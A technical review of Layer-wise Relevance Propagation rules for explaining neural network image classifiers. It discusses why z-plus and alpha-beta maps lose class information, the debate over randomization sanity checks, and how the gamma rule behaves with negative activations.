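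In absLRP, the backward pass starts with 1 at the chosen class and a small negative value at every other class, so negative relevance, shown in blue, marks what supports the other classes. Vukadin and colleagues tested the method with a new measure that multiplies two scores. One checks whether the map responds sensibly as parts of the image are masked, and the other checks whether relevance falls on the right picture in a mosaic of four. On VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, absLRP scored 0.272, RAP 0.097 and alpha1-beta0 0.001. Most of the gap between absLRP and alpha1-beta0 came from the mosaic score (0.676 against 0.003), and much less from the masking score (0.396 against 0.318). This suggests that the contrast between classes, more than the new denominator, is the main cause. On ResNet-50, an older contrastive version of LRP did as well as absLRP, and RAP scored close to zero.

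Of the three proposals, only R-LRP still shows inhibition as negative relevance. It keeps LRP-0's ratio of positive to negative relevance but avoids LRP-0's instability. The barely active neuron from earlier, with contributions of 5, 3, −4 and −3.99, passes down only about 0.013, 0.008, −0.01 and −0.01 under R-LRP. Like the flat rule, R-LRP reduces the noise without favoring either sign. However, it does not conserve relevance exactly. Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a factor, but at a single neuron that factor is the neuron's sum divided by its number of inputs, which differs from neuron to neuron. R-LRP therefore also shifts relevance toward neurons with large sums.

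In one study, researchers tested whether negative relevance carries information by blacking out all but the most relevant pixels of handwritten digits and running a small convolutional network on the resulting images. With every method they tried, accuracy rose above 95% when they kept a few percent of the pixels, then fell somewhat when they kept between about 20% and 80%. The researchers interpreted the dip as a sign that pixels with negative relevance matter too. When they instead ranked pixels by absolute relevance under R-LRP, the top 5% were enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit, although the signed ranking did better with fewer pixels than that. This result fits their interpretation, but the dip may have occurred only because half-blackened images look unlike anything in the network's training data.

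### The reply, and an example from brain scans

Those who prefer alpha1-beta0 reply that many users want to know only what supports the output. They can add that negative relevance is hard to tell from noise when both signs are concentrated in the same places, as Nam and colleagues found. For example, scattered blue (negative) pixels on a dog are poor evidence that anything about the dog counted against the class.

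Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a convolutional network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using brain MRI scans. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. The researchers then explained its Alzheimer's score with the alpha-beta rule, using five values of beta from 0 to 1.

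One study of Alzheimer's classification used a beta of 0 for its main analysis because higher values make the map sparser. Healthy-looking tissue lowers the Alzheimer's score. Neurons in higher layers cover larger parts of the brain, so one neuron may take in a small damaged structure together with the healthy tissue around it. With a higher beta, inhibition from the healthy tissue reduces the relevance of the damaged structure. Early Alzheimer's can affect small, localized areas, so a sparse map might miss the damage doctors most need to see.

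The hippocampus, which is important for memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Böhle and colleagues compared its volume with the relevance it received in correctly classified patients. A negative correlation means that smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance.

| Beta | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with hippocampal volume | −0.560 | −0.562 | −0.525 | −0.457 | −0.361 |

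They conclude that maps with a beta near 0 are more biologically meaningful. The maps looked broadly similar at every beta, and the ranking of brain regions by total relevance was fairly stable, but the ranking by how much more relevance patients had than healthy people was unstable.

The correlations are good evidence that a beta of 1 obscures a known sign of the disease, but they do not support dropping negative contributions entirely, since a beta of 0.25 did just as well as 0. The test also covers only evidence for Alzheimer's, which is what a positive-only map shows best. Böhle and colleagues use their maps to ask "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?" A doctor asking why the network missed a patient would need to know what spoke against AD, and at a beta of 0 the map does not directly show the tissue that lowered the score.

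## The objection that the maps ignore the class being explained

If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, the map for "zebra" should differ from the map for "elephant". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested whether z-plus maps differ by class. They used z-plus in every layer except the first to explain ImageNet photographs on three standard networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). For each photograph they made a map for each of the network's top three classes, and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained an elephant and a zebra, the map for each class marked both animals.

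In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) gave a mathematical reason for this and made it a general objection to rules that favor positive contributions. They used alpha1-beta0 on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 distance between them (the summed absolute differences) was only 0.000371. The last layer determines which class the network predicts, so a map that hardly depends on that layer cannot explain the prediction.

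### Why z-plus maps for different classes converge

The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a vector. Z-plus computes the vector for the layer below by multiplying this one by a matrix, whose column for each neuron lists the shares that the neuron gives to its inputs. No share is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Over $n$ layers the matrices multiply:

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R_{\text{output}}$$

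The smallest useful example has two neurons in every layer. Each passes 0.6 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 0.4 to the other one. The explanation starts from (1, 0) for the first class and (0, 1) for the second. The table shows how these two vectors change through three layers, and its last two columns show the same for a matrix with negative entries.

| Layers passed | First class, $\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$ | Second class, same matrix | First class, $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | Second class, same matrix |
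|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | (14, −13) | (−13, 14) |

With the first matrix, the maps for the two classes are nearly the same after three layers.

Sixt and colleagues explain the general case with a picture of a shrinking cone. The columns of the first matrix, drawn as arrows from the origin, have no negative coordinates, so they all point into the same quadrant and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old arrows in non-negative amounts, which always lies inside the old cone. In the toy case, the two arrows are 22.6 degrees apart after one layer, 4.6 after two and 0.9 after three.

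When the cone has shrunk to a line, every column of the product points in the same direction $c$, so the product is a rank-1 matrix, $c\,\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives $c$ times the scalar $\gamma^T v$. The upper layers can therefore change only the map's scale and sign, and software usually rescales a map before displaying it.

Their theorem states that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix under the following conditions:

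- The matrices approach a limit, and their sizes stay bounded. (If several sizes recur, the matrices of each size must approach their own limit.)
- No matrix has a column of zeros, and neither does the limit.
- No two columns of the limit are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, this means that no two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs.

The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Mixing cannot widen this angle, so its cosine never falls, and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, it must approach a limit. If that limit were less than 1, the cosine would keep growing by at least a fixed factor and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The limit must therefore be 1, except for the excluded matrices, where this contradiction does not arise.

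A real network has a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with sizes like those in VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little.

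Convolutions slow the convergence more. Two neurons at distant positions have no inputs in common, so their columns are orthogonal, which is the case the theorem excludes. If every convolution covered only one position, the relevance would converge separately at each position, and the upper layers could still determine how much each position gets. Overlapping kernels, such as the usual 3 by 3 ones, gradually mix the positions too. A stack of convolutions therefore loses information about which channels were relevant at a position before it loses information about which positions were relevant.

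### The same mechanism makes the maps smooth

In the toy case, the first matrix multiplies every difference by 0.2 at each layer. This makes the map smooth, since two neighboring neurons that started at 1 and 0 end at 0.504 and 0.496. It also removes almost all of the map's dependence on the class, since the same factor shrinks the difference between the two maps.

Alpha2-beta1 produces the second matrix when one input excites each neuron and the other inhibits it. This matrix triples the difference at each layer, so the maps for the two classes stay clearly different. But the neighboring pixels in each map end at 14 and −13, which appear as dark red beside dark blue, and the total absolute relevance grows from 1 to 27.

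The two matrices belong to different networks, so the example does not compare two rules on the same network. On the second network, z-plus would drop the inhibition and each neuron would pass all its relevance straight down, so the columns would be orthogonal and the maps would stay distinct. Alpha2-beta1 also behaves less simply on real networks than in the toy case, because each neuron has hundreds of inputs instead of two.

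A rough calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose every neuron has $n$ inputs, whose contributions all have the same size and random signs. Under the alpha-beta rule, each input gets a share of either $2\alpha/n$ or $-2\beta/n$. If two relevance patterns have the same total, passing them down one layer preserves that total but multiplies the difference between them by about

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

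because the random shares mostly average out. A neuron in the second convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 576 inputs (3 by 3 positions in 64 channels), so $\sqrt{n}$ is 24. The factor is then 0.04 for alpha1-beta0, 0.125 for alpha2-beta1 and 0.375 for alpha5-beta4. All three shrink the difference between classes, and a larger beta only slows this down.

The numerator, $\alpha+\beta$, is the amplification. In this simple model, a rule with less amplification gives a less noisy map but also loses class differences sooner. Under LRP-0, the $n$ random contributions nearly cancel, so the typical amplification is about $\sqrt{n}$ and the factor is about 1, and the map keeps both class differences and noise. These numbers indicate only a tendency, because trained weights are not random and the model ignores the spatial layout of convolutions.

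### Three tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs, and on a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

The random-logit test compares the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, while the others scored between about 0.4 and 0.8.

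Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the next test, parameter randomization, in 2018 as a sanity check. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the original. The same methods stood out because their maps stayed nearly the same even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers, when the network could no longer classify anything.

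Neither test shows where in the network the information disappears, so Sixt and colleagues devised a third, called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downward, and computed the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. If the matrices below have reached rank 1, the vectors point in the same or opposite directions and the cosine is 1 or −1. They used five random vectors per photograph and traced 1,000 paths per method.

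- Under alpha1-beta0 the cosine converged among the fastest. Even in the six-layer network, its median was above 0.999999.
- Alpha2-beta1 also reached at least 0.99, despite its negative entries.
- Alpha5-beta4 converged less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50. Its maps were also noisier.
- LRP-0 did not converge. It equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, and the matrices in a gradient have entries of both signs.
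- DeepLIFT did not converge either. This method explains the difference between a network's output for the image and its output for a reference image, such as a blurred copy.

DeepLIFT provides the most direct evidence about the cause. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams, but a negative weight moves relevance from one stream to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange without changing the rest of the method, DeepLIFT converged too. Negative relevance therefore preserves information about the class only if it mixes with the positive relevance, and the result for alpha2-beta1 shows that it must do so in sufficient amounts.

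The tests also count against the earlier explanation by Gu and colleagues, who blamed the pattern of active ReLUs and the choice of inputs in max-pooling because these stay the same whichever class is explained. They determine which neurons can receive relevance, but LRP-0 uses the same pattern and choices and does not converge. The loss of class information must therefore come from how a rule divides relevance among those neurons.

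Later measurements support the objection for rules applied throughout a network. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) report a similarity of 1.00 in a random-logit test on VGG-16 with z-plus in all layers. Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of 1.00 between the maps for the top two classes under both z-plus and repaired alpha2-beta1.

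One reason so few people noticed the defect, according to Sixt and colleagues, is that it is easy to blame the network for a strange map when there is no correct map to compare it with. Another is that most photographs in the standard collections show a single object, so a map that marks the object looks right for any class. They add that the defect may do little harm in some applications, such as the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, where local low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

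### Using the rules only in the lower layers

Practitioners usually address this objection by using a composite, which keeps the gamma and alpha-beta rules out of the fully connected layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that such composites also put more of the relevance on the object than LRP-0 or alpha1-beta0 alone.

The score is the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box divided by the share of the image the box covers, so an evenly spread map scores 1. Pascal VOC photographs often contain objects of several classes, while the ImageNet photographs have one labeled class each.

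| Setup | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha1-beta0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| LRP-0 or epsilon above, alpha1-beta0 in the convolutional layers | 2.66 | 1.70 |

Uniform alpha1-beta0 scores higher than LRP-0 on ImageNet but lower on Pascal VOC, where maps lose points for marking every object in the picture. CaffeNet is also shallower than the other network, which reduces the noise in LRP-0. But depth alone would not explain why the composite does so much better than uniform alpha1-beta0 on Pascal VOC, since both use the same rule in the convolutional layers.

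Pahde and colleagues tested composites more directly. They first merged each network's batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, into the neighboring layers. The table gives the similarity between the map for the original class and the map for another class chosen at random.

| Network | Z-plus in every layer | Composite with epsilon and z-plus | Composite with alpha2-beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
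| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

On all four networks, the composites' maps depend on the class much more than the uniform z-plus maps do.

Sixt and colleagues also examined composites and judged them less favorably. On VGG-16, the maps changed when they randomized the upper layers. The relevance vectors stayed distinct in the fully connected layers, which used LRP-0, but began to converge as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. The upper layers could therefore brighten or darken whole regions of the map, but not change which details it highlighted within a region. Suppose a cat's ear activates both a fur detector and an edge detector. A composite can show that the ear mattered for "cat", but the pattern within the ear would look much the same if only one of the two detectors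 had mattered.

On ResNet-50 they concluded that composites do not solve the problem even at the level of regions. This network has only one fully connected layer, and the global average below it gives every position of the last convolutional layer the same gradient. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 kernels can mix relevance across the whole picture.

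The ResNet-18 scores of 0.61 and 0.70 suggest that this conclusion is too strong for residual networks in general. ResNet-18 has far fewer layers than ResNet-50, so its maps have fewer steps in which to converge. The upper layers of a composite also enlarge the differences between classes before relevance reaches the lower layers. In the toy case, suppose LRP-0 at the top had produced (3, −2) for one class and (−2, 3) for the other, instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1). After three layers of the first matrix, the maps are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), which are five times as far apart as before, although each still totals 1. But a similarity score drops whether the class changes the details of a map or only the brightness of its regions, so the measurements by Pahde and colleagues do not refute what Sixt and colleagues found on VGG-16.

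A heatmap from a VGG-16 composite can show whether the classifier relied on the cat or the dog, which is enough for many purposes. It is less reliable evidence of which features of the cat counted, because the fine detail comes mostly from the lower layers and would be similar for any class that relies on the same region.

### Subtracting the map of an opposite class

Gu and colleagues kept z-plus and changed what they did with the maps. Their method, contrastive LRP, makes a second map for an opposite concept such as "not zebra", subtracts it from the first, and sets negative values to zero. They built the opposite concept in two ways:

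- The first spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there.
- The second starts from the zebra output with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed, as Zhang and colleagues had done for Excitation Backprop.

Both concepts start with the same total relevance as the zebra, so conservation makes the two maps comparable without rescaling. In photographs with zebras and elephants, each contrastive map marked only the animals of the class being explained.

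To measure the improvement, Gu and colleagues found the most relevant point of each map, covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch there with average values, and recorded how much the correct class's score fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Z-plus | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
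| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain over z-plus is at least 25% on AlexNet but only about 4% to 5% on VGG-16, where Guided Backprop does best. But the test uses only one point per map, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so there is often no second object to exclude. Gu and colleagues also found that maps for similar classes remained similar.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not prevent the convergence. In the toy case, subtracting (0.496, 0.504) from (0.504, 0.496) gives (0.008, −0.008), which correctly identifies the neuron that favors the first class. The common part cancels exactly because both maps have the same total. But the result is 0.8% of the original difference, and every further layer cuts it to a fifth, so after enough layers only rounding errors would be left. Contrastive LRP can therefore recover class information that z-plus has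 made faint, but not information that the lower layers have already averaged away.

### Whether randomization tests are fair

Several of LRP's developers dispute the parameter-randomization test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues note that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP do badly on this test but beat the gradient methods in tests of faithfulness. They argue that the randomization test is at fault.

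The similarity measure favors noisy maps. Structural similarity includes the covariance between two maps, and two independent noise patterns have an expected covariance of zero. A method that produced random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Part of the gradient methods' good performance may come from their noise.

Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the grass should stay blank in any faithful map. Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 with a composite that used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with gamma falling from 1 to 0.01 over the layers. They randomized everything above layer 12 with five different random seeds. Faces, a fish's outline, a golf ball and its hole stayed relevant, either positively or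 negatively, while a lake surface and the grass stayed irrelevant.

Skip connections carry activations around a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer may not destroy the network's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The explanation also barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection.

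They add a probabilistic argument for ReLU networks in general. It compares two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times as large as the other's, when both have random weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero. By their theorem, the probability that the weaker group contributes more to a positively driven neuron is at most about 3%. Strongly active regions therefore tend to dominate the output both before and after randomization. The advantage shrinks when the weak neurons are more numerous, and with a hundred times as many of them, the same formula gives 25%.

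These are good reasons not to rank methods by their randomization scores, and Binder and colleagues object only to that use of the test. They accept that an explanation should change when the parameters do, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether it changes at all.

Their reply is weaker against the other evidence. The random-logit test leaves the trained network intact, so the argument about surviving structure in a randomized network does not directly apply. The point about noise applies and may explain some of the low similarity scores for LRP-0, but it cannot explain why z-plus scores 1.00. The cosine measure does not use structural similarity.

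Even so, a high random-logit score is not always a defect. When a photograph shows one object, the network has little else to respond to, so accurate maps for different classes may cover the same area. Pahde and colleagues found that merging batch normalization into other layers often made the maps for different classes more similar while improving localization, which they attributed to the maps focusing more on the object. That could explain moderately high scores, but it is a poor explanation for nearly identical maps of a picture with two animals.

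### Reading the map as information the network used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that the maps hardly change with the class being explained. They propose that a map from z-plus or Guided Backprop shows the input information that the network used, rather than how much each pixel supported a class.

The argument starts with a network that has one hidden layer and random weight vectors, with every direction equally likely. Only neurons whose weights point roughly the same way as the input are active. A rule that removes the negative terms adds up the weights of these neurons. With enough of them, the sum points in the same direction as the input, so the map is a copy of the image. A theorem also shows, under assumptions about the weights, that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer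 below. Randomizing the upper layers does not undo this alignment, so the map still reproduces the image.

Experiments on VGG-16 fit this account. Maps from a network with random weights resembled the input more than maps from the trained network did. In the trained network's maps, background details such as leaves and branches faded, but the bird's edges remained. Zheng and colleagues infer that the higher layers filter out the background.

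Zheng and colleagues also tried to show that their theory predicts more than the rival ones. To test the rank-1 account of Sixt and colleagues, they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layers, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The maps lost much of their content, whereas randomizing the weights had changed them little. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the rank-1 account, which they read as predicting that no change to the upper weights matters. But that account holds only under certain conditions, and deleting nearly all the weights can violate them by leaving columns of zeros or neurons with no inputs in common. The experiment shows that the upper layers matter when they stop mixing relevance, which is consistent with the theorem.

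To answer Binder and colleagues, they started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10% of its nonzero activations. The two maps differed when they started from the bottom layers, but both matched the original map when they started from higher layers. This suggests that large activations are not the whole explanation. Convergence to a rank-1 matrix would also produce this result, since the starting vector matters less as the number of layers below it grows.

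Their proof has a gap for the z-plus rule. They omit the rule's normalization because software rescales maps before displaying them. But z-plus normalizes each neuron separately, so omitting this step changes the map's pattern as well as its scale.

The new interpretation has practical uses. Zheng and colleagues fed maps back into a network as images and found that it made more errors on pictures for which the map alone did not support its decision. They used Guided Backprop, so the result may not hold for LRP. But accepting the interpretation means conceding the main point of the objection. If a map shows what information the network extracted from the picture, and the map is the same for "cat" and "dog", it does not explain why the network chose "cat".

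### What happens with a finite gamma

The theorem covers the gamma rule only in the limit of infinite gamma, where it becomes the z-plus rule. For any finite gamma, the matrices have negative entries wherever an input inhibits an active neuron. Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule.

In the rough calculation for random contributions, the share of a class difference that survives a layer depends on the amplification. The amplification is limited to 9 for a gamma of 0.25 and 3 for a gamma of 1, which match the values for alpha5-beta4 and alpha2-beta1. With 576 inputs, each layer would multiply class differences by at most about 0.375 or 0.125, respectively. At a gamma of 0.1, the limit is 21 and the factor could be as high as 0.875, so most of the difference could survive a layer. A small gamma should therefore preserve more class information than z-plus, but the rule probably loses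 some at the values people use.

The most useful measurements come from Pahde and colleagues, who divided the layers of VGG-13, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-16, into four groups: lower, middle and upper convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers. They tested every combination of gammas of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 across the four groups, with and without merged batch normalization, for 2,592 setups in total. The random-logit score depended mostly on the gamma in the fully connected layers. The gamma in the lowest three convolutional layers mainly affected how stable the maps were under small changes to the image.

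This supports the usual composite, which does not use the gamma rule in the fully connected layers. It is weaker evidence about fine detail, because the random-logit score does not distinguish a map with different details from one with the same details at a different brightness. Running the cosine test on a gamma composite, starting at the top of the convolutional layers, would show whether the details themselves differ.

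## Networks whose activations can be negative

The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$. In a ReLU network this enlarges the positive contributions, because no activation above the first layer is negative. Many newer networks have negative activations throughout. A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative sum by a small constant instead of replacing it with zero. The GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, dips to about −0.17 for negative sums. Layer normalization shifts the activations at each position to a mean of zero, so many of them are negative. A positive weight turns a negative activation into a negative contribution, so in these networks the gamma rule can enlarge negative contributions as well as positive ones, although it is meant to favor the positive ones.

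### A neuron whose relevances get the wrong sign

Suppose a neuron has no bias and two inputs, with activations −7 and −3 and weights −1 and 2. The contributions are 7 and −6, which sum to 1, and we assume the neuron's relevance is also 1. The first input raised the sum and the second lowered it, and LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 7 and −6.

With $\gamma = 1$, the plain gamma rule doubles the weight of 2 and leaves the weight of −1 unchanged. The second contribution becomes −12, and the denominator falls to 7 − 12 = −5. The first input gets 7/(−5) = −1.4 and the second gets −12/(−5) = 2.4. Both relevances have the wrong sign, but they still add up to 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

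### The generalized gamma rule

Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, extended the rule to negative activations. Their network reads digits from two sources, handwriting and photographs of house numbers, and they trained it so that its internal representation would not reveal which source a digit came from. It used leaky ReLUs, so the plain gamma rule did not fit. Their version has one case for neurons with a positive sum and another for neurons with a negative sum:

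$$
\begin{aligned}
R_j = {} & \sum_{k:\, z_k > 0} \frac{a_j^+ (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+) + a_j^- (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^-)}{\sum_{j} \left[ a_j^+ (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+) + a_j^- (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^-) \right]}\, R_k \\
& + \sum_{k:\, z_k < 0} \frac{a_j^+ (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^-) + a_j^- (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j} \left[ a_j^+ (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^-) + a_j^- (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+) \right]}\, R_k
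\end{aligned}
$$

The sums in the denominators include the bias as an input with an activation of 1. An activation is either positive or negative, so one of the two terms in each numerator is always zero. In the first case, the rule pairs positive activations with enlarged positive weights and negative activations with enlarged negative weights, both of which produce positive contributions. The second case swaps the pairings, which increases the negative contributions.

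Written in terms of contributions, each numerator simplifies to $z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+$ if the neuron's sum is positive and $z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^-$ if it is negative. The rule thus multiplies a contribution by $1+\gamma$ if it has the same sign as the neuron's sum and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the example, the sum is positive, so with $\gamma = 1$ the contribution of 7 doubles to 14 and the −6 stays the same. The new sum is 8, and the inputs get 14/8 = 1.75 and −6/8 = −0.75. The table compares the two rules on this neuron at several values of gamma.

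| Gamma | Plain rule, first input | Plain rule, second input | Generalized rule, first input | Generalized rule, second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 7 | −6 | 7 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | −16.5 | 4.53 | −3.53 |
| 0.25 | −14 | 15 | 3.18 | −2.18 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 10 | −0.12 | 1.12 | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| Limit of large gamma | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plain rule distorts relevances most at small gammas. Its denominator is $7 - 6(1+\gamma)$, which reaches zero at $\gamma = 1/6$, between the common settings of 0.1 and 0.25. Near that point it gives larger relevances than LRP-0 does, although gamma is meant to make them smaller. As gamma grows toward infinity, the rule assigns all the relevance to the input that lowered the neuron's activation.

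The generalized rule cannot fail in this way. With $P$ and $N$ as before, both including the bias, the denominator is $z_k + \gamma P$ when the neuron's sum $z_k$ is positive and $z_k - \gamma N$ when it is negative. In both cases, the denominator is at least as far from zero as $z_k$. For a neuron without a bias, the amplification therefore stays below $(2+\gamma)/\gamma$, the same limit as for the plain rule in a ReLU network.

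A neuron with contributions of 3 and −5 illustrates the second case. They sum to −2, which is also the neuron's relevance if it is a linear output neuron. LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 3 and −5. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions become 3 and −10, which sum to −7, and the relevances become 0.86 and −2.86. The negative relevance is now larger in magnitude relative to the positive one because the rule favors contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output.

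In a ReLU network, the terms with $a_j^-$ are zero because no activation is negative. Neurons with negative sums have an activation of zero and receive no relevance, so the second case adds nothing. The remaining terms, $a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$, give the plain gamma rule.

Andéol and colleagues first merged batch normalization into the convolutions, then used $\gamma = 0.25$ in layers 1 to 17 and $\gamma = 0$ in layers 18 to 35, because they consider robustness most important in the first layers. With $\gamma = 0$ everywhere, the procedure would again equal gradient times input. A leaky ReLU multiplies its sum by 1 or the small constant, and that factor is also its slope, so the step that proves the equality for ReLU networks still works.

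Their maps took on the colors of the digit. They concluded that the network still relied partly on color to recognize digits, even though they had trained it to represent colored and black-and-white digits alike. They did not compare this setting of gamma with others, so the example illustrates the rule without testing it.

The generalized rule is harder to program than the plain one. The program splits the activations by sign and pairs each half with two altered copies of the weights, one with the positive weights enlarged and one with the negative weights enlarged. It also needs an ordinary forward pass to find the sign of each neuron's sum. Zennit's gamma rule uses this generalized form, so its users get the right behavior without checking the signs of the activations.

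### Standardized data in ordinary ReLU networks

Negative values can also enter a ReLU network through its inputs. People usually standardize tabular data, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes below-average values negative. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) worked with such data in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* and used the generalized gamma rule in every layer.

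One study aimed to explain why a model is unsure. It trained ten networks on the same data and took the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. It then made an LRP map for each network and computed how the relevances varied across the maps. A feature whose relevance varies a lot between networks is a source of uncertainty.

To test the explanations, they removed features from most to least relevant and measured how fast the uncertainty fell. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the area under the curve (lower is better) averaged 0.269 over seven datasets, compared with 0.291 when they used gradient times input for the individual maps. The gamma rule did better on six datasets and tied on the seventh. For a second kind of uncertainty estimate, which switches off random neurons in a single network, the averages were 0.354 and 0.371, and the gamma rule did better on four of the seven datasets.

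These were ReLU networks, in which gradient times input is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of gamma, which was modest but fairly consistent. It does not measure how much the generalized rule improved on the plain one. In these networks, the two rules differ only in the first layer and, when a prediction is negative, in the output layer.

For photographs of faces, Bley and colleagues used gammas of 0.1 in the convolutional layers and 0.01 in the dense ones. For electricity prices they used 0.3 and 0.1. The price data raised another problem with signed inputs. A feature with a value of zero gets no relevance under any gamma because it contributes nothing, but in standardized data zero is the average. They therefore replaced each input $x$ with four, $1-x$, $1+x$, $2-x$ and $2+x$, which cannot all be zero at once.

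### ConvNeXt-Tiny

Gibaru and Nyiri used ConvNeXt-Tiny to test how the rules behave when hidden values can be positive or negative. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network from 2022 with GELUs and layer normalization. Each of its 18 blocks transforms its input and adds the result back to that input, an operation called a residual sum.

Gibaru and Nyiri passed relevance through a GELU unchanged, as is usual for a ReLU. Layer normalization needed more care because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the activations. Doubling all the activations leaves the normalized values the same, so if the gradient includes the effect of the activations on the standard deviation, gradient times input sums to zero across the layer. They avoided this by holding the standard deviation constant, which makes the layer a weighted sum.

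Z-plus lost 45% of the output in the median photograph. The loss occurred at residual sums where both contributions were negative, which left z-plus no positive contribution to give relevance to. A convolutional neuron with hundreds of inputs hardly ever has only negative contributions, but a residual sum has just two, and both would be negative a quarter of the time if their signs were random.

The fallback that makes alpha2-beta1 conserve relevance also works for z-plus. With it, the two negative contributions shared the relevance of such a sum, and z-plus conserved the output.

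At a neuron with contributions of 3 and −5, z-plus with the fallback still gives all the relevance to the input contributing 3, because a positive contribution exists. But the neuron's value is negative, and that input made it less negative. The generalized gamma rule with a large gamma would give nearly all the relevance to the input contributing −5.

The repaired alpha2-beta1 rule kept the signed total correct, but the total absolute relevance grew to 21 times the output in the median photograph. Residual sums may be partly responsible. If a block's input contributes 10 to the sum and its transformation contributes −0.1, alpha2-beta1 turns each unit of relevance into two units for the input and minus one for the transformation, although the transformation barely affects the sum. A convolution sends many positive and negative shares to the layer below, where they partly cancel, whereas a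 residual sum concentrates them on two recipients.

Gibaru and Nyiri also ran their patch-blurring test of faithfulness on this network.

| Rule | Area between the curves (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.063 |
| LRP-0 | 0.216 |
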